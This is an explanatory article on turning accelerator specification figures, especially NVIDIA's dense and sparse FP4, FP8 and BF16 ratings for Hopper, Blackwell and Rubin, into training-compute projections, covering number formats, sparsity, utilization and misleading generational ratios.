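# Choosing which FLOP figure to count when projecting AI compute from accelerator specifications

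## What a chip's FLOP figures measure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Forecasters follow it because models with more training compute have tended to be more capable. To project it a few years ahead, they usually start from how many chips there will be and how many operations each can perform per second. Manufacturers' specification sheets list several figures for operations per second. NVIDIA rates its Rubin GPU, the processor in its Vera Rubin data-centre systems, at 50 petaFLOP/s for "NVFP4 inference" (running a finished model), 35 for "NVFP4 training", 17.5 for FP8 and 4 for BF16. A petaFLOP/s is $10^{15}$ operations per second. NVFP4, FP8 and BF16 are number formats, and the digits in each name give the number of bits used to store one number.

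All four ratings describe the same chip, and the largest is 12.5 times the smallest. NVIDIA also scales them up to whole sites. The 40,000 Rubin GPUs it assigns to a 100-megawatt site come to 2 zettaFLOP/s ($2 \times 10^{21}$) on the first rating and 160 exaFLOP/s ($1.6 \times 10^{20}$) on the last. Press coverage tends to lead with the larger ratings. Tom's Hardware describes 50 petaFLOP/s as Rubin's headline figure, and ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives site-level totals only for the two NVFP4 ratings. Which rating belongs in a forecast of training compute depends partly on how developers will train their models, but one first has to know what each rating counts.

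### Operations and matrix multiplication

A floating-point number is a computer's form of scientific notation: a sign, a few significant digits, and an exponent that fixes where the point goes. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one piece of arithmetic on such numbers, typically an addition or a multiplication. FLOP is a count, like kilometres driven, and FLOP/s is a rate, like kilometres per hour. (Vendors write the rate as "FLOPS", which looks like the plural of the count.)

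Nearly all the operations in a neural network are the multiplications and additions in weighted sums. In a layer with N inputs and M outputs, where every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, each output takes N multiplications and about N additions, so the whole layer takes about 2 × N × M operations. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives this figure in its methods page, *Estimation*. The layer has N × M weights, the parameters that training adjusts, so it takes about two operations per parameter for every token (a word or a piece of one) that passes through. In the 2017 transformer, the design from which today's language models descend, a block of two such layers expands 1,024 numbers to 4,096 and shrinks them back to 1,024. It has 8.4 million parameters and takes about 17 million operations per token.

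A layer's weights form a matrix, and the inputs for a batch of tokens form another, so running the layer on the batch means multiplying the two. The network's other operations, such as normalising values or applying a nonlinear function, use each number once or a few times, whereas the matrix multiplication uses it thousands of times. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, treats these element-wise operations as negligible.

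Chip designers therefore spend much of their silicon on tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of matrices and do little else. NVIDIA's Rubin has 896 of them, according to a company engineering post. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), also from NVIDIA, describes how they work. A tensor core reads two blocks of numbers in a narrow format, multiplies them pair by pair, adds the products, and keeps the running total in a wider format to limit rounding errors. Rubin's tensor cores take in twice as many pairs per clock cycle along the summed dimension as those of Blackwell, the previous generation, so a multiplication that needs four passes on Blackwell needs two on Rubin.

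A chip's peak rate is the number of arithmetic units, times the operations each can finish in one clock cycle, times the cycles per second. Reaching this rate would require every unit to have new numbers to work on in every cycle, which never holds for long in a real training run. The hardware performs a multiplication and the addition after it as one fused step, which chip vendors count as two FLOP. Some papers count it as one, and Epoch AI doubles their figures to match the vendors' ratings.

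### Number formats

What remains is the format. Engineers write the layout of a floating-point format as ExMy: one bit for the sign, x bits for the exponent, and y bits for the mantissa, the digits after the leading 1. *A Power-Efficient Hardware Implementation of L-Mul* (2024) gives the usual rule for turning those bits into a number:

$$\text{value} = (-1)^{\text{sign}} \times 2^{\,\text{exponent} - \text{bias}} \times (1 + \text{fraction}), \qquad \text{bias} = 2^{x-1} - 1$$

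The 4-bit format E2M1 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. Its exponent field holds 0, 1, 2 or 3, with a bias of 1, and its single mantissa bit adds either nothing or a half. Exponents 1, 2 and 3 give the pairs 1 and 1.5, 2 and 3, and 4 and 6. Exponent 0 is a special case without the leading 1, and it gives 0 and 0.5. Those values alone aren't enough to train a network, so FP4 schemes such as NVFP4 attach a shared scale factor to each small block of numbers.

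The table compares the common formats. Its last two columns show how each format rounds π, and Rubin's rate for formats of that width.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | π becomes | Rubin, petaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.1415927 | 0.13 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.140625 | 4 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 3.25 | 17.5 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 3.0 | 17.5 |
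| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 35 |

BF16 keeps FP32's eight exponent bits but drops most of its digits, so it covers the same range with less precision. FP8 has only eight bits in total, and *FP8-LM* (2023) presents its two layouts as a trade between range and precision. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022), which set out both layouts, recommends E4M3 for weights and activations (the values passed between layers) and E5M2 for gradients (the correction signals sent backwards during training). It also raised E4M3's largest value from 240 to 448 by using most of the bit patterns that other formats reserve for infinity and errors. Inputs can still exceed that range. In *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats, an input of 1,000 becomes 448 under one vendor convention for E4M3 and "not a number" under another, and the standard permits both.

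Narrower numbers are faster for two reasons. The first is that they need smaller multipliers. Binary multiplication works like long multiplication, which multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. BF16 has eight significant bits (seven stored, plus the leading 1), so multiplying two BF16 numbers takes 64 one-bit products. E4M3 has four significant bits and takes 16 products, while E2M1 has two and takes 4. A designer can fit many more of the small multipliers into the same area, but not sixteen times as many for E2M1 as for BF16, because the wiring and the wide running totals do not shrink along with the multipliers.

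The second reason is memory. Rubin's 288 gigabytes hold 144 billion numbers in BF16, twice that in FP8 and nearly four times that in FP4. The number of values the chip can move between memory and tensor cores per second rises in the same ratios, but bandwidth is still a constraint. NVIDIA's pages list it as 19.2 or 22 terabytes per second. At about 20, the chip can fetch some 10 trillion BF16 numbers per second, while its tensor cores can perform 4,000 trillion operations. To keep the tensor cores busy, each number must therefore be used in about 400 operations every time it is fetched. In FP4 the figure is nearly 900. Large matrix multiplications allow that much reuse, but most other work does not, so it should be harder to keep a chip busy at its FP4 rate than at its BF16 rate.

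Halving the bits in a number format does not speed up every chip by the same factor. On Rubin, moving from BF16 to FP8 multiplies the rate by 4.4, but moving from FP8 to FP4 only doubles it. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reports that even within the Blackwell family, FP4 runs at twice the FP8 rate on GB200 and three times the FP8 rate on GB300. Engineers decide how much silicon each format gets, and ServeTheHome reports that NVIDIA describes dedicated silicon for low-precision operations. A forecaster therefore cannot get a chip's BF16 rate by dividing its FP4 rate by four. For Rubin, that would give 8.75 petaFLOP/s, more than double the true figure.

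### What a model needs

The figures so far count the operations a chip could perform. The number of operations a training run requires is a different quantity, and one can calculate it without knowing which chip is used.

Running a layer forward costs two operations per parameter per token. Training then goes backward through the network, and for each layer this takes two further matrix multiplications of the same size: one works out how the layer's inputs should have differed, the other how its weights should change. That makes three multiplications at two operations per parameter each, and hence the standard rule:

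$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) applies the rule to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens and gets $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, only the active parameters count. The rule also leaves out the computation that compares tokens with one another in the attention layers, which grows with the length of the text. This omission is small for typical training texts. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the rule's estimate of $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP with a detailed count of $4.06 \times 10^{25}$, a gap of about 6%.

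The rule doesn't refer to a number format, so training the same model on the same tokens gives the same count in BF16 as in FP4. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", with no minimum precision, and the Commission's guidelines tell developers to count all operations equally. Epoch AI applies no multiplier for precision either. *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, justifies this on the grounds that the total number of operations is the primary driver of capabilities. That is an empirical claim, and it holds only to the extent that training in a narrow format produces about as good a model. If FP4 training turned out noticeably worse, $10^{25}$ FLOP in FP4 would produce a worse model than $10^{25}$ in BF16, but the published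 counts would be the same.

### From a rate to a projection

For a model that does not exist yet, parameters and tokens are unknown, so the forecaster has to come at the same quantity from the hardware side:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{dense peak rate} \times \text{utilization} \times \text{seconds}$$

"Dense" means that the rate counts only operations the chip performs. Rubin's 50 petaFLOP/s is a sparse rating, which also credits the chip with multiplications by zero that it skips. Utilization is the share of the peak that the run turns into progress on the model:

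$$\text{utilization} = \frac{6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens per second}}{\text{chips} \times \text{dense peak rate in a named format}}$$

The numerator of utilization counts only operations the model needs, so it excludes the repeats when a run computes some values twice to save memory, as many do. Utilization is well below 100% because tensor cores wait for data from memory or other chips, and because some steps cannot start until others finish. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, and Erben and colleagues give 20–60% for language models. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, recommend assuming 30% for large language models, though they say they are unsure of the best figure.

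In one example, the Commission applies the formula to a past model that used 370,000 hours on H100 chips (NVIDIA's main AI processor two generations before Rubin), at 989 teraFLOP/s and 50% utilization. The result is about $6.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The Commission asks for the hardware's "peak theoretical performance" without naming a format, but 989 teraFLOP/s is the H100's dense 16-bit rate, and Erben and colleagues state explicitly that the peak must be for the format used in training. Epoch AI's study of training hardware also uses the peak for the training format, and assumes the most likely format when a developer has not disclosed it.

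The formula multiplies its inputs, so an error in the rate changes the result by the same factor. Suppose 1,000 Rubin GPUs train a model for 30 days at 40% utilization. The run comes to $4.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP at the BF16 rate and $5.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP at the sparse NVFP4 rate. The first figure is below the $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold above which the EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and the second is about five times that threshold. By comparison, going from the bottom to the top of Epoch AI's typical utilization range, 30% to 50%, raises the result by a factor of 1.7.

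For finished models, one can often check the FLOP rate by estimating compute both from the hardware and from the parameter rule. Erben and colleagues report that the two estimates usually agree, and differ by a factor of two at most even when some inputs are guesses, so a rate 12.5 times too high would be obvious. A projection for 2028 has no parameter count to compare with, so the same mistake could go unnoticed.

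The utilization also has to be measured against the same peak rate it is multiplied by. If each GPU in a run does 1.6 petaFLOP/s of useful work, that is 40% of Rubin's BF16 peak, 9% of its FP8 peak, and 3% of its sparse NVFP4 figure. Multiplying any of these peaks by its own percentage gives the right answer. Applying the 40% from an old BF16 run to a new chip's FP4 rating is a mistake, because it amounts to assuming that developers will switch to FP4 for practically all of the work and keep the tensor cores just as busy.

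## Turning the printed figure into a dense rate for one GPU

The projection formula needs the dense peak rate of a single GPU, and specification sheets do not always print it. In its H100 datasheet, NVIDIA lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s for BF16. The dense rate is half of that, about 989. The number 989 does appear on the sheet, but in the row for TF32, a wider format, where it is a sparse rate. To get from a printed figure to the one a forecast needs, work through these steps in order:

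1. Read the footnotes to find out which rows are dense and which are sparse.
2. Remove sparsity. Use the manufacturer's own dense figure if there is one, and halve the sparse figure only if a footnote or a second document supports it.
3. Divide totals for a rack or a superchip (a board that joins GPUs to a CPU) by the number of GPUs in it.
4. Check whether "GPU" means a package, which is the finished component, or a die, which is one piece of silicon inside it.
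5. Write down the exact variant and the date of the page.

NVIDIA has no fixed convention for printing dense and sparse rates. The H100 datasheet has one number per row and marks sparse rates with an asterisk, which NVIDIA (2024) explains as "Shown with sparsity. Specifications 1/2 lower without sparsity". Ordinary FP32 has no asterisk, so its figure needs no halving. For the A100, NVIDIA prints "312 TFLOPS | 624 TFLOPS*", with the dense rate on the left. For the GB200 rack's FP4 rate, it prints "1,440 | 720 PFLOPS", with the sparse rate on the left. A reader who took the left-hand number for both would get twice the GB200's dense rate.

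A footnote can also be wrong. On its page for the DGX GB300, a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, NVIDIA lists 720 petaFLOP/s in FP8 "without sparsity", or 10 per GPU. But NVIDIA's engineering post *Inside NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* lists 5 petaFLOP/s dense and 10 sparse for the same GPU. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reports that FP4 runs at three times the FP8 rate on this chip. Since the dense FP4 rate is 15 petaFLOP/s, the dense FP8 rate should be 5. The 720 is therefore almost certainly a sparse total, and a forecaster who trusted the footnote would double the chip's dense FP8 rate.

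### Structured sparsity

The sparse ratings for the A100, H100 and Blackwell assume 2:4 structured sparsity, which NVIDIA introduced with the A100. At least two weights in each group of four neighbouring weights must be zero, and the tensor core skips two of those zeros.

Suppose a group of weights is 0.9, −0.1, 0.2 and −1.2, and the inputs they multiply are 2, 1, 3 and 1. The dense calculation takes four multiplications:

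$$1.8 - 0.1 + 0.6 - 1.2 = 1.1$$

To make the group sparse, software sets the two weights closest to zero to exactly zero, which leaves 0.9, 0, 0 and −1.2. It then stores only the 0.9 and the −1.2, along with a note that they belong in positions one and four. The tensor core reads the positions, picks out the matching inputs (2 and 1), and does two multiplications:

$$1.8 - 1.2 = 0.6$$

Skipping two of the four multiplications halves the time. The sparse rating still includes all four multiplications and their additions, so it counts eight FLOP when the hardware performs only four. NVIDIA calls the doubled figures "effective" rates in a footnote to its A100 launch specifications.

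The answer has also changed, from 1.1 to 0.6. The 2:4 sparsity rule removes two weights from every group of four, even if all four are large, and removes no more than two if all four are tiny. Retraining the remaining weights of a finished model can recover some of the lost accuracy. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, attributes the minimal adoption of 2:4 sparsity to accuracy losses from this rigid pattern, especially at low precision, and elsewhere says that no one uses it. NVIDIA's A100 page describes the feature under inference, not training.

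Sparsity is harder to use in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. The weights start out random and change at every step, so software has to choose which ones to drop before the model has learned which ones matter. The groups of four also have to run along the dimension that the tensor core sums over. That dimension is the layer's inputs in the forward pass and its outputs in the backward pass, where the weight matrix is transposed, so a pattern that satisfies the rule in the forward pass will usually break it in the backward pass. The multiplication that computes how the weights should change doesn't use the weights, so dropping some of them doesn't speed it up.

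Sparse weights therefore speed up only one of the three multiplications in training a layer. If that one takes half as long, the layer takes 2.5 units of time instead of 3, so it trains 1.2 times as fast. Developers could raise this to 1.5 times by using only patterns that satisfy the rule along both rows and columns. But that would cut the number of permitted patterns for a four-by-four block of weights from 1,296 to 90, so software would more often have to drop a weight that matters. Even a developer who pretrains with 2:4 weights should not expect the doubled rate on the datasheet.

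### Where halving works and where it fails

For the older chips, halving the sparse figure gives the correct dense rate. In BF16, the H100 goes from 1,979 to 989 teraFLOP/s and the A100 from 624 to 312. Halving also works for the GB200, whose FP4 rating per GPU is 20 petaFLOP/s sparse and 10 dense. That it worked for three generations helps explain why people treat it as a rule.

Halving the sparse figure gives the wrong dense FP4 rate for the GB300. NVIDIA lists the rack's FP4 totals as 1,440 petaFLOP/s sparse and 1,080 dense, or 20 and 15 per GPU, a ratio of 1.33. NVIDIA had raised the dense rate by half over the GB200 and left the sparse rate unchanged. The GB300's FP8 ratio is still 2, so two rows of the same table need different divisors. SemiAnalysis takes the FP4 change as a response to programmers ignoring structured sparsity, and notes that AMD dropped the feature for the 8-bit,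 6-bit and 4-bit MX formats on its MI355X to save silicon area.

Rubin's sparse figure of 50 petaFLOP/s is 1.43 times the 35 petaFLOP/s that NVIDIA labels dense. The figures of 17.5 petaFLOP/s for FP8 and 4 petaFLOP/s for BF16 are also dense, so halving them would be a mistake.

Secondary pages often get this wrong. mirrorfrog's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform Deep Dive* halves Rubin's 50 petaFLOP/s to get a "dense" rate of 25, then keeps halving for wider formats, listing 25 for sparse FP8, 12.5 for BF16 and 6.25 for FP32. Compared with NVIDIA's figures, its dense FP4 rate is 29% too low and its BF16 rate is 3.1 times too high, so a projection based on this listing could be too low or too high. The error also skews comparisons between vendors. mirrorfrog puts AMD's MI400, at 40 petaFLOP/s dense, 60% ahead of Rubin, but the lead is 14% with Rubin's actual dense rate of 35. Multiplying the per-GPU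 figure by the number of GPUs would have exposed a problem, because the same listing gives a 72-GPU rack a peak of 1.4 exaFLOP/s, while 72 times 50 petaFLOP/s is 3.6 exaFLOP/s.

*NVIDIA System* (Sun) makes the opposite error by doubling the B300's dense 15 petaFLOP/s to get a sparse 30, whereas NVIDIA lists 20. Verda, a cloud provider, lists 15 for the GB300 in a table headed "without sparsity (divide by 2)". It is unclear from the heading whether Verda has already halved the figures or readers should, and 15 is not half of any figure NVIDIA publishes for that chip. For the GB200, Verda lists 9 in FP4 and 2.25 in BF16, but NVIDIA's rack totals work out to 10 and 2.5 per GPU. Verda probably copied both numbers from its column for the standalone B200, where the same figures appear.

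### What Rubin's 50 petaFLOP/s assumes

NVIDIA did not at first describe the 50 petaFLOPS figure as sparse. *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, a technical post by NVIDIA, gave 50 for inference and 35 for training, with a footnote to the 50 that read "Transformer Engine compute". The Transformer Engine is NVIDIA's name for the hardware and software that manage low-precision arithmetic. The post attributes the figure to new "hardware-accelerated adaptive compression", which "enables up to 50 PetaFLOPS NVFP4 for inference". SemiAnalysis remarked at the time that sparse FLOPs were notably missing from the Rubin announcement. NVIDIA has since added the sparse label to its product page, and an August 2026 table in Tom's Hardware repeats it.

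Accounts of how the compression works differ somewhat. SemiAnalysis describes an engine that finds sparsity on the fly and removes zeros from the data stream. According to ServeTheHome, NVIDIA described a 2:4 format at Hot Chips 2026 that is more general than the one it previously used for NVFP4 and skips *near-zero* values in the attention and feed-forward layers. Removing exact zeros doesn't change the result, but skipping near-zero values makes it approximate, as in the worked example above, though the error is smaller if the values are tiny. NVIDIA claims that most models need no changes or fine-tuning.

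The main difference from the older scheme is that the hardware can apply the newer one to activations as well as to weights pruned beforehand. Some operations are still dense, though. For example, one recipe NVIDIA recommends for attention starts with a dense multiplication that scores every token against the others, and uses the sparsity features only after that.

So the 50 is an "up to" figure that assumes the work is inference in NVFP4 and the data contain enough small values to skip. If skipping two of every four multiplications doubled the speed, the sparse rate would be twice 35, or 70. Since the rating is 50, something else must limit the chip, which might be power, the supply of data or the work of finding the small values. The 2:4 pattern is therefore not enough to work out Rubin's dense rate from its sparse one, so the dense rate has to be looked up.

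NVIDIA specifies the dense figure of 35 for NVFP4 training, but pretraining could come to use the sparse path. ServeTheHome reports that NVIDIA presents structured sparsity and compression as suited to both training and inference, and sparsity that the hardware finds by itself would avoid the need to choose weights in advance. A forecaster would have reason to switch to the sparse figure if a developer reported a large pretraining run on the sparse path with little loss of quality. The switch would raise the rate by a factor of at most 1.43, and only for the part of the work done in FP4.

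### Racks, packages and dies

NVIDIA often quotes totals for larger units. The headline figures for Vera Rubin are 100 petaFLOP/s for a superchip with two GPUs, 200 for a compute tray with two superchips, and 3,600 for a rack with 72 GPUs. Each comes to 50 petaFLOP/s per GPU. Resellers sometimes round the totals. OpenZeka's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives the rack 1,400 and 1,100 petaFLOP/s in FP4, which works out to 19.4 and 15.3 per GPU. A rounding error of 2–3% hardly matters in a forecast, but odd decimals like these are a sign that someone has rounded the total.

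Dividing by the wrong number of GPUs is a more serious error. The H100 has a single die, but Blackwell and Rubin GPUs each join two dies in one package, which software treats as one GPU. In 2025 NVIDIA announced that it would count dies from Rubin onwards, a change that SemiAnalysis classed as "Jensen math", after NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang. NVIDIA therefore called the Rubin rack, which has 72 packages, NVL144. By 5 January 2026, when NVIDIA (2026) published its technical post on the platform, the company had gone back to counting packages and called the same rack NVL72.

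A forecaster who divides the rack's totals by 144 gets plausible numbers that are easy to mistake for the dense rate of one GPU. The sparse total of 3,600 gives 25, which is the correct sparse rate for one die and also mirrorfrog's incorrect dense rate for a whole GPU. The dense FP4 total of 2,520 gives 17.5, which is Rubin's dense FP8 rate per package.

The same confusion affects chip counts. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data, Huang said that NVIDIA had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, but he was counting dies, and there were three million packages. At 2.5 petaFLOP/s each in BF16, three million packages come to $7.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s. Multiplying six million by the rate for a package would double that total.

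The number of CPUs sometimes shows whether a GPU count refers to packages or dies. NVIDIA says a Japanese project with the company Noetra has 27,500 Rubin GPUs and 13,750 Vera CPUs. That is two GPUs per CPU, the same ratio as on a superchip, so the count must be in packages. The site's dense BF16 rate is then 110 exaFLOP/s.

### Variants and dates

Chips with nearly the same name can have different ratings. Epoch AI notes that GPUs in GB200 and GB300 systems are rated about 10% higher than standalone B200s and B300s. For FP4, Exxact, a server vendor, lists 1,440 petaFLOP/s for the 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack and 144 for eight B200s, or 20 and 18 per GPU. The gap is wider for the H100. The standard PCIe card is rated at 1,513 teraFLOP/s for sparse BF16, or about 757 dense, and the SXM version that large clusters use is rated 31% higher. The A100 has the same rating in all four versions on NVIDIA's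 datasheet.

A label such as "training" isn't enough to identify the rate either. Exxact lists an eight-GPU B200 system at 72 petaFLOP/s for training, or 9 per GPU. That figure matches both the B200's dense FP4 rate and twice its dense FP8 rate, so it is ambiguous unless the format and sparsity are also given.

Specifications also change before a chip ships, and sometimes afterwards. In an article on the Rubin CPX, a related chip for inference, SemiAnalysis gave the main Rubin GPU 33.3 petaFLOP/s of dense FP4 and 20.5 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The dense FP4 rate is now 35 petaFLOP/s, and the bandwidth rose to 22 terabytes per second in NVIDIA's technical post but is now 19.2 on the product page. NVIDIA also edits pages in place, and last changed the January post on 21 April 2026. A forecaster who saves a copy of the page can later tell whether a discrepancy is a mistake or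 a revision.

### Dense rates per GPU

The table gives dense rates per package, in petaFLOP/s. A dash means that NVIDIA lists no tensor-core rate for that format.

| GPU | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.312 | – | – |
| H100 (SXM) | 0.989 | 1.979 | – |
| GB200 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| GB300 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 |
| Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 |

NVIDIA publishes dense figures for the A100 and Rubin in every format shown, and for the GB200 and GB300 in FP8 and FP4. The H100 figures are half of the starred ones on its datasheet. The two BF16 entries of 2.5 are the least direct, because they rely on inferring that the 360 petaFLOP/s NVIDIA's rack pages give for both the GB200 and GB300 systems, or 5 per GPU, is sparse. The inference looks safe, since 360 is exactly half of the sparse FP8 figure in the same table, 720, and SemiAnalysis independently lists the GB200 at 2.5 dense. All of these rates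 are upper limits. In a footnote to the A100 launch specifications, NVIDIA bases the peak rates on the boost clock, the fastest speed the chip reaches when power and temperature allow.

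## How growth from Hopper to Rubin depends on the format

From NVIDIA's H100 (Hopper) to the GB200 (Blackwell), the dense rate of one GPU rose by a factor of 2.5 in both BF16 and FP8, so either format gives the same growth rate for those years. From the GB200 to Rubin, growth depends on the format. BF16 rises by a factor of 1.6, from 2.5 to 4 petaFLOP/s, while FP8 and FP4 each rise by a factor of 3.5, from 5 to 17.5 and from 10 to 35. The GB300 matches the GB200 in BF16 and FP8 but is faster in FP4, so the FP4 gain from the GB300 to Rubin is only a factor of 2.3.

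Rubin is therefore anywhere from 1.6 to 3.5 times as fast as a Blackwell GPU, before anyone counts sparsity. NVIDIA's advertised ratios go higher.

### The "5×" and "3.3×" claims

When NVIDIA launched Rubin in January 2026, it claimed up to 5 times Blackwell's inference performance and 3.5 times its training performance. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* (2026) repeated both ratios, with the GB200 as the baseline and no mention of sparsity. NVIDIA's technical post on the platform lists Blackwell at 10 petaFLOP/s for both inference and training. That is Blackwell's dense FP4 rate; its sparse rate is 20 petaFLOP/s. The 5× ratio therefore compares Rubin's sparse rate of 50 petaFLOP/s with Blackwell's dense rate. The ratio is 3.5 if both rates are dense and 2.5 if both are sparse.

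HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) notes the mismatch and also gets 2.5, but suggests that NVIDIA may have compared a whole Rubin GPU with a single Blackwell die. That would explain the 10, which is the sparse rate of one Blackwell die. But NVIDIA's table lists two compute dies for both GPUs, so the 10 must be the dense rate of the whole package.

One argument for the 5× is that hardly anyone used Blackwell's 2:4 sparsity, so 10 petaFLOP/s was the most a GB200 could do in practice. If Rubin's compression works on unmodified models, as NVIDIA claims, users may be able to approach 50. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, expect the new scheme to catch on better than the old one, but add that many engineers are sceptical and that the 50 could turn out to be "purely marketing". Five months later, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026),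 in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, noted that NVIDIA had published no accuracy data, and that early benchmark results from the cloud company CoreWeave did not appear to use the feature. ServeTheHome reports that NVIDIA has since shown sparse results tracking dense ones on several benchmarks, but NVIDIA made those measurements itself. The dispute is about inference, and for training NVIDIA itself claims 3.5×.

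The 3.3× figure dates from March 2025, when NVIDIA first gave specifications for the Rubin rack. According to CRN's *10 Big Nvidia GTC 2025 Announcements* (2025), the company promised 3.6 exaFLOP/s for FP4 inference and 1.2 for FP8 training, and said the rack would be 3.3 times faster than the GB300 rack. The baseline was dense here too, since 3.6 divided by 3.3 is 1.09, which is close to the GB300 rack's dense FP4 total of 1.08 and well below its sparse total of 1.44.

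NVIDIA had labelled the 3.6 exaFLOP/s only as "inference", and it was reasonable at the time to read it as a dense figure. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) did so in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, writing that Rubin would offer 50 petaFLOP/s of dense FP4, more than triple the B300. The ratio to FP8 supported this reading, because 3.6 is three times Rubin's 1.2 exaFLOP/s for FP8, and dense FP4 also runs at three times the FP8 rate on the GB300. SemiAnalysis later cut its dense figure to 33.3 petaFLOP/s, only twice the FP8 rate. On the final figure of 35 petaFLOP/s, Rubin's dense FP4 rate is 2.3 times the GB300's. StorageReview lists 1.44 exaFLOP/s for the GB300 rack and 3.6 for Rubin, which gives the sparse ratio of 2.5.

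The FP8 half of the claim was correct. The GB300 rack has a dense FP8 total of 0.36 exaFLOP/s, and Rubin's original figure of 1.2 exaFLOP/s is 3.3 times that. Rubin's FP8 rate has since risen slightly, which brings the ratio to 3.5.

| Advertised ratio | What it divides, petaFLOP/s per GPU | Dense to dense | Sparse to sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× GB200, FP4 | 50 sparse by 10 dense | 3.5× | 2.5× |
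| 3.3× GB300, FP4 | 50 sparse by 15 dense | 2.3× | 2.5× |
| 3.3× GB300, FP8 | 16.7 dense by 5 dense | 3.3× | – |

NVIDIA used the dense baseline a third time for the NVL144 CPX, a planned version of the rack with 144 extra inference chips. TechSpot reports 8 exaFLOP/s for it, 7.5 times the performance of the GB300 rack, which implies a baseline of 1.07 exaFLOP/s. With the dense rates that SemiAnalysis lists for the two kinds of chip, the total is 5.3 exaFLOP/s, or 4.9 times the baseline. According to Patel and colleagues, NVIDIA's rule is to quote its headline rates with sparsity. In these generational comparisons, NVIDIA applied that rule only to the new chip.

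### Annual growth since the H100

The H100 came out in 2022 and Rubin in 2026. To turn the change between them into a yearly rate, take the fourth root:

$$\text{growth per year} = \left(\frac{\text{Rubin rate}}{\text{H100 rate}}\right)^{1/4}$$

The last column of the table shows the rate a GPU would reach in 2030 if the same growth continued for another four years. All rates are in petaFLOP/s.

| Formats compared | H100, 2022 | Rubin, 2026 | Ratio | Growth per year | 2030 |
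|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.989 | 4 | 4.0 | 1.42× | 16 |
| FP8 | 1.979 | 17.5 | 8.8 | 1.72× | 155 |
| Dense FP8 to dense FP4 | 1.979 | 35 | 17.7 | 2.05× | 619 |
| Dense BF16 to sparse FP4 | 0.989 | 50 | 50.6 | 2.67× | 2,528 |

The BF16 rate doubles about every two years. Comparing the H100's dense BF16 rate with Rubin's headline figure instead gives a doubling every eight and a half months. Both trends start from 0.989 petaFLOP/s in 2022. They differ by a factor of 12.5 in 2026 and, if extrapolated, by a factor of 156 (12.5 squared) in 2030. The mismatched comparison overstates the growth rate as well as the current chip's performance, so the error grows the further the trend is extrapolated.

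These rates are calculated between two points, so they depend on the dates. If the two chips were three and a half years apart instead of four, the BF16 rate would be 1.49× a year and the mixed one 3.07×. A longer series in 16-bit formats helps check the BF16 rate. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a conference talk he gave as NVIDIA's chief scientist, Dally (2023) puts the V100 of 2017 at 125 teraFLOP/s. FP16 and BF16 run at the same rate on NVIDIA's recent chips, so the series can continue in either format. Throughput rises 2.5 times to the A100, 3.2 times to the H100, 2.5 times to the GB200 and 1.6 times to Rubin. This averages 1.47× a year over the nine years, close to the 1.42× since the H100, though the latest step is the smallest.

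Rubin also has two dies in the package where Hopper has one, which accounts for a factor of two in the fourfold BF16 gain. Per die, the BF16 rate doubled in four years. Power per GPU more than tripled. Dally lists the H100 at 700 watts, and Chu and colleagues give Rubin up to 2,300. Dividing each chip's peak rate by its maximum power shows that performance per watt improved by only 23% in BF16 over the four years, and by a factor of 2.7 in FP8. The growth rates in the table therefore suit projections that start from a number of GPUs. In projections that start from megawatts, they would overstate growth because they don't account for the increase in power per GPU.

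### Why the formats have drifted apart

On the H100 and GB200, each halving of the number of bits doubles the rate, so FP4 runs at 4 times the BF16 rate on the GB200. The ratio rises to 6 on the GB300 and 8.75 on Rubin.

Chu and colleagues break Rubin's gain over the GB200 into parts. A GPU consists of many identical blocks called streaming multiprocessors, each with its own tensor cores. Rubin has 224 of them where the GB200 has 160, which is 1.4 times as many. The clock runs 1.25 times as fast, at 2.38 gigahertz. Each block can also do twice as many FP4 or FP8 multiplications per cycle, thanks to its wider tensor cores. Multiplied together:

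$$1.4 \times 1.25 \times 2 = 3.5$$

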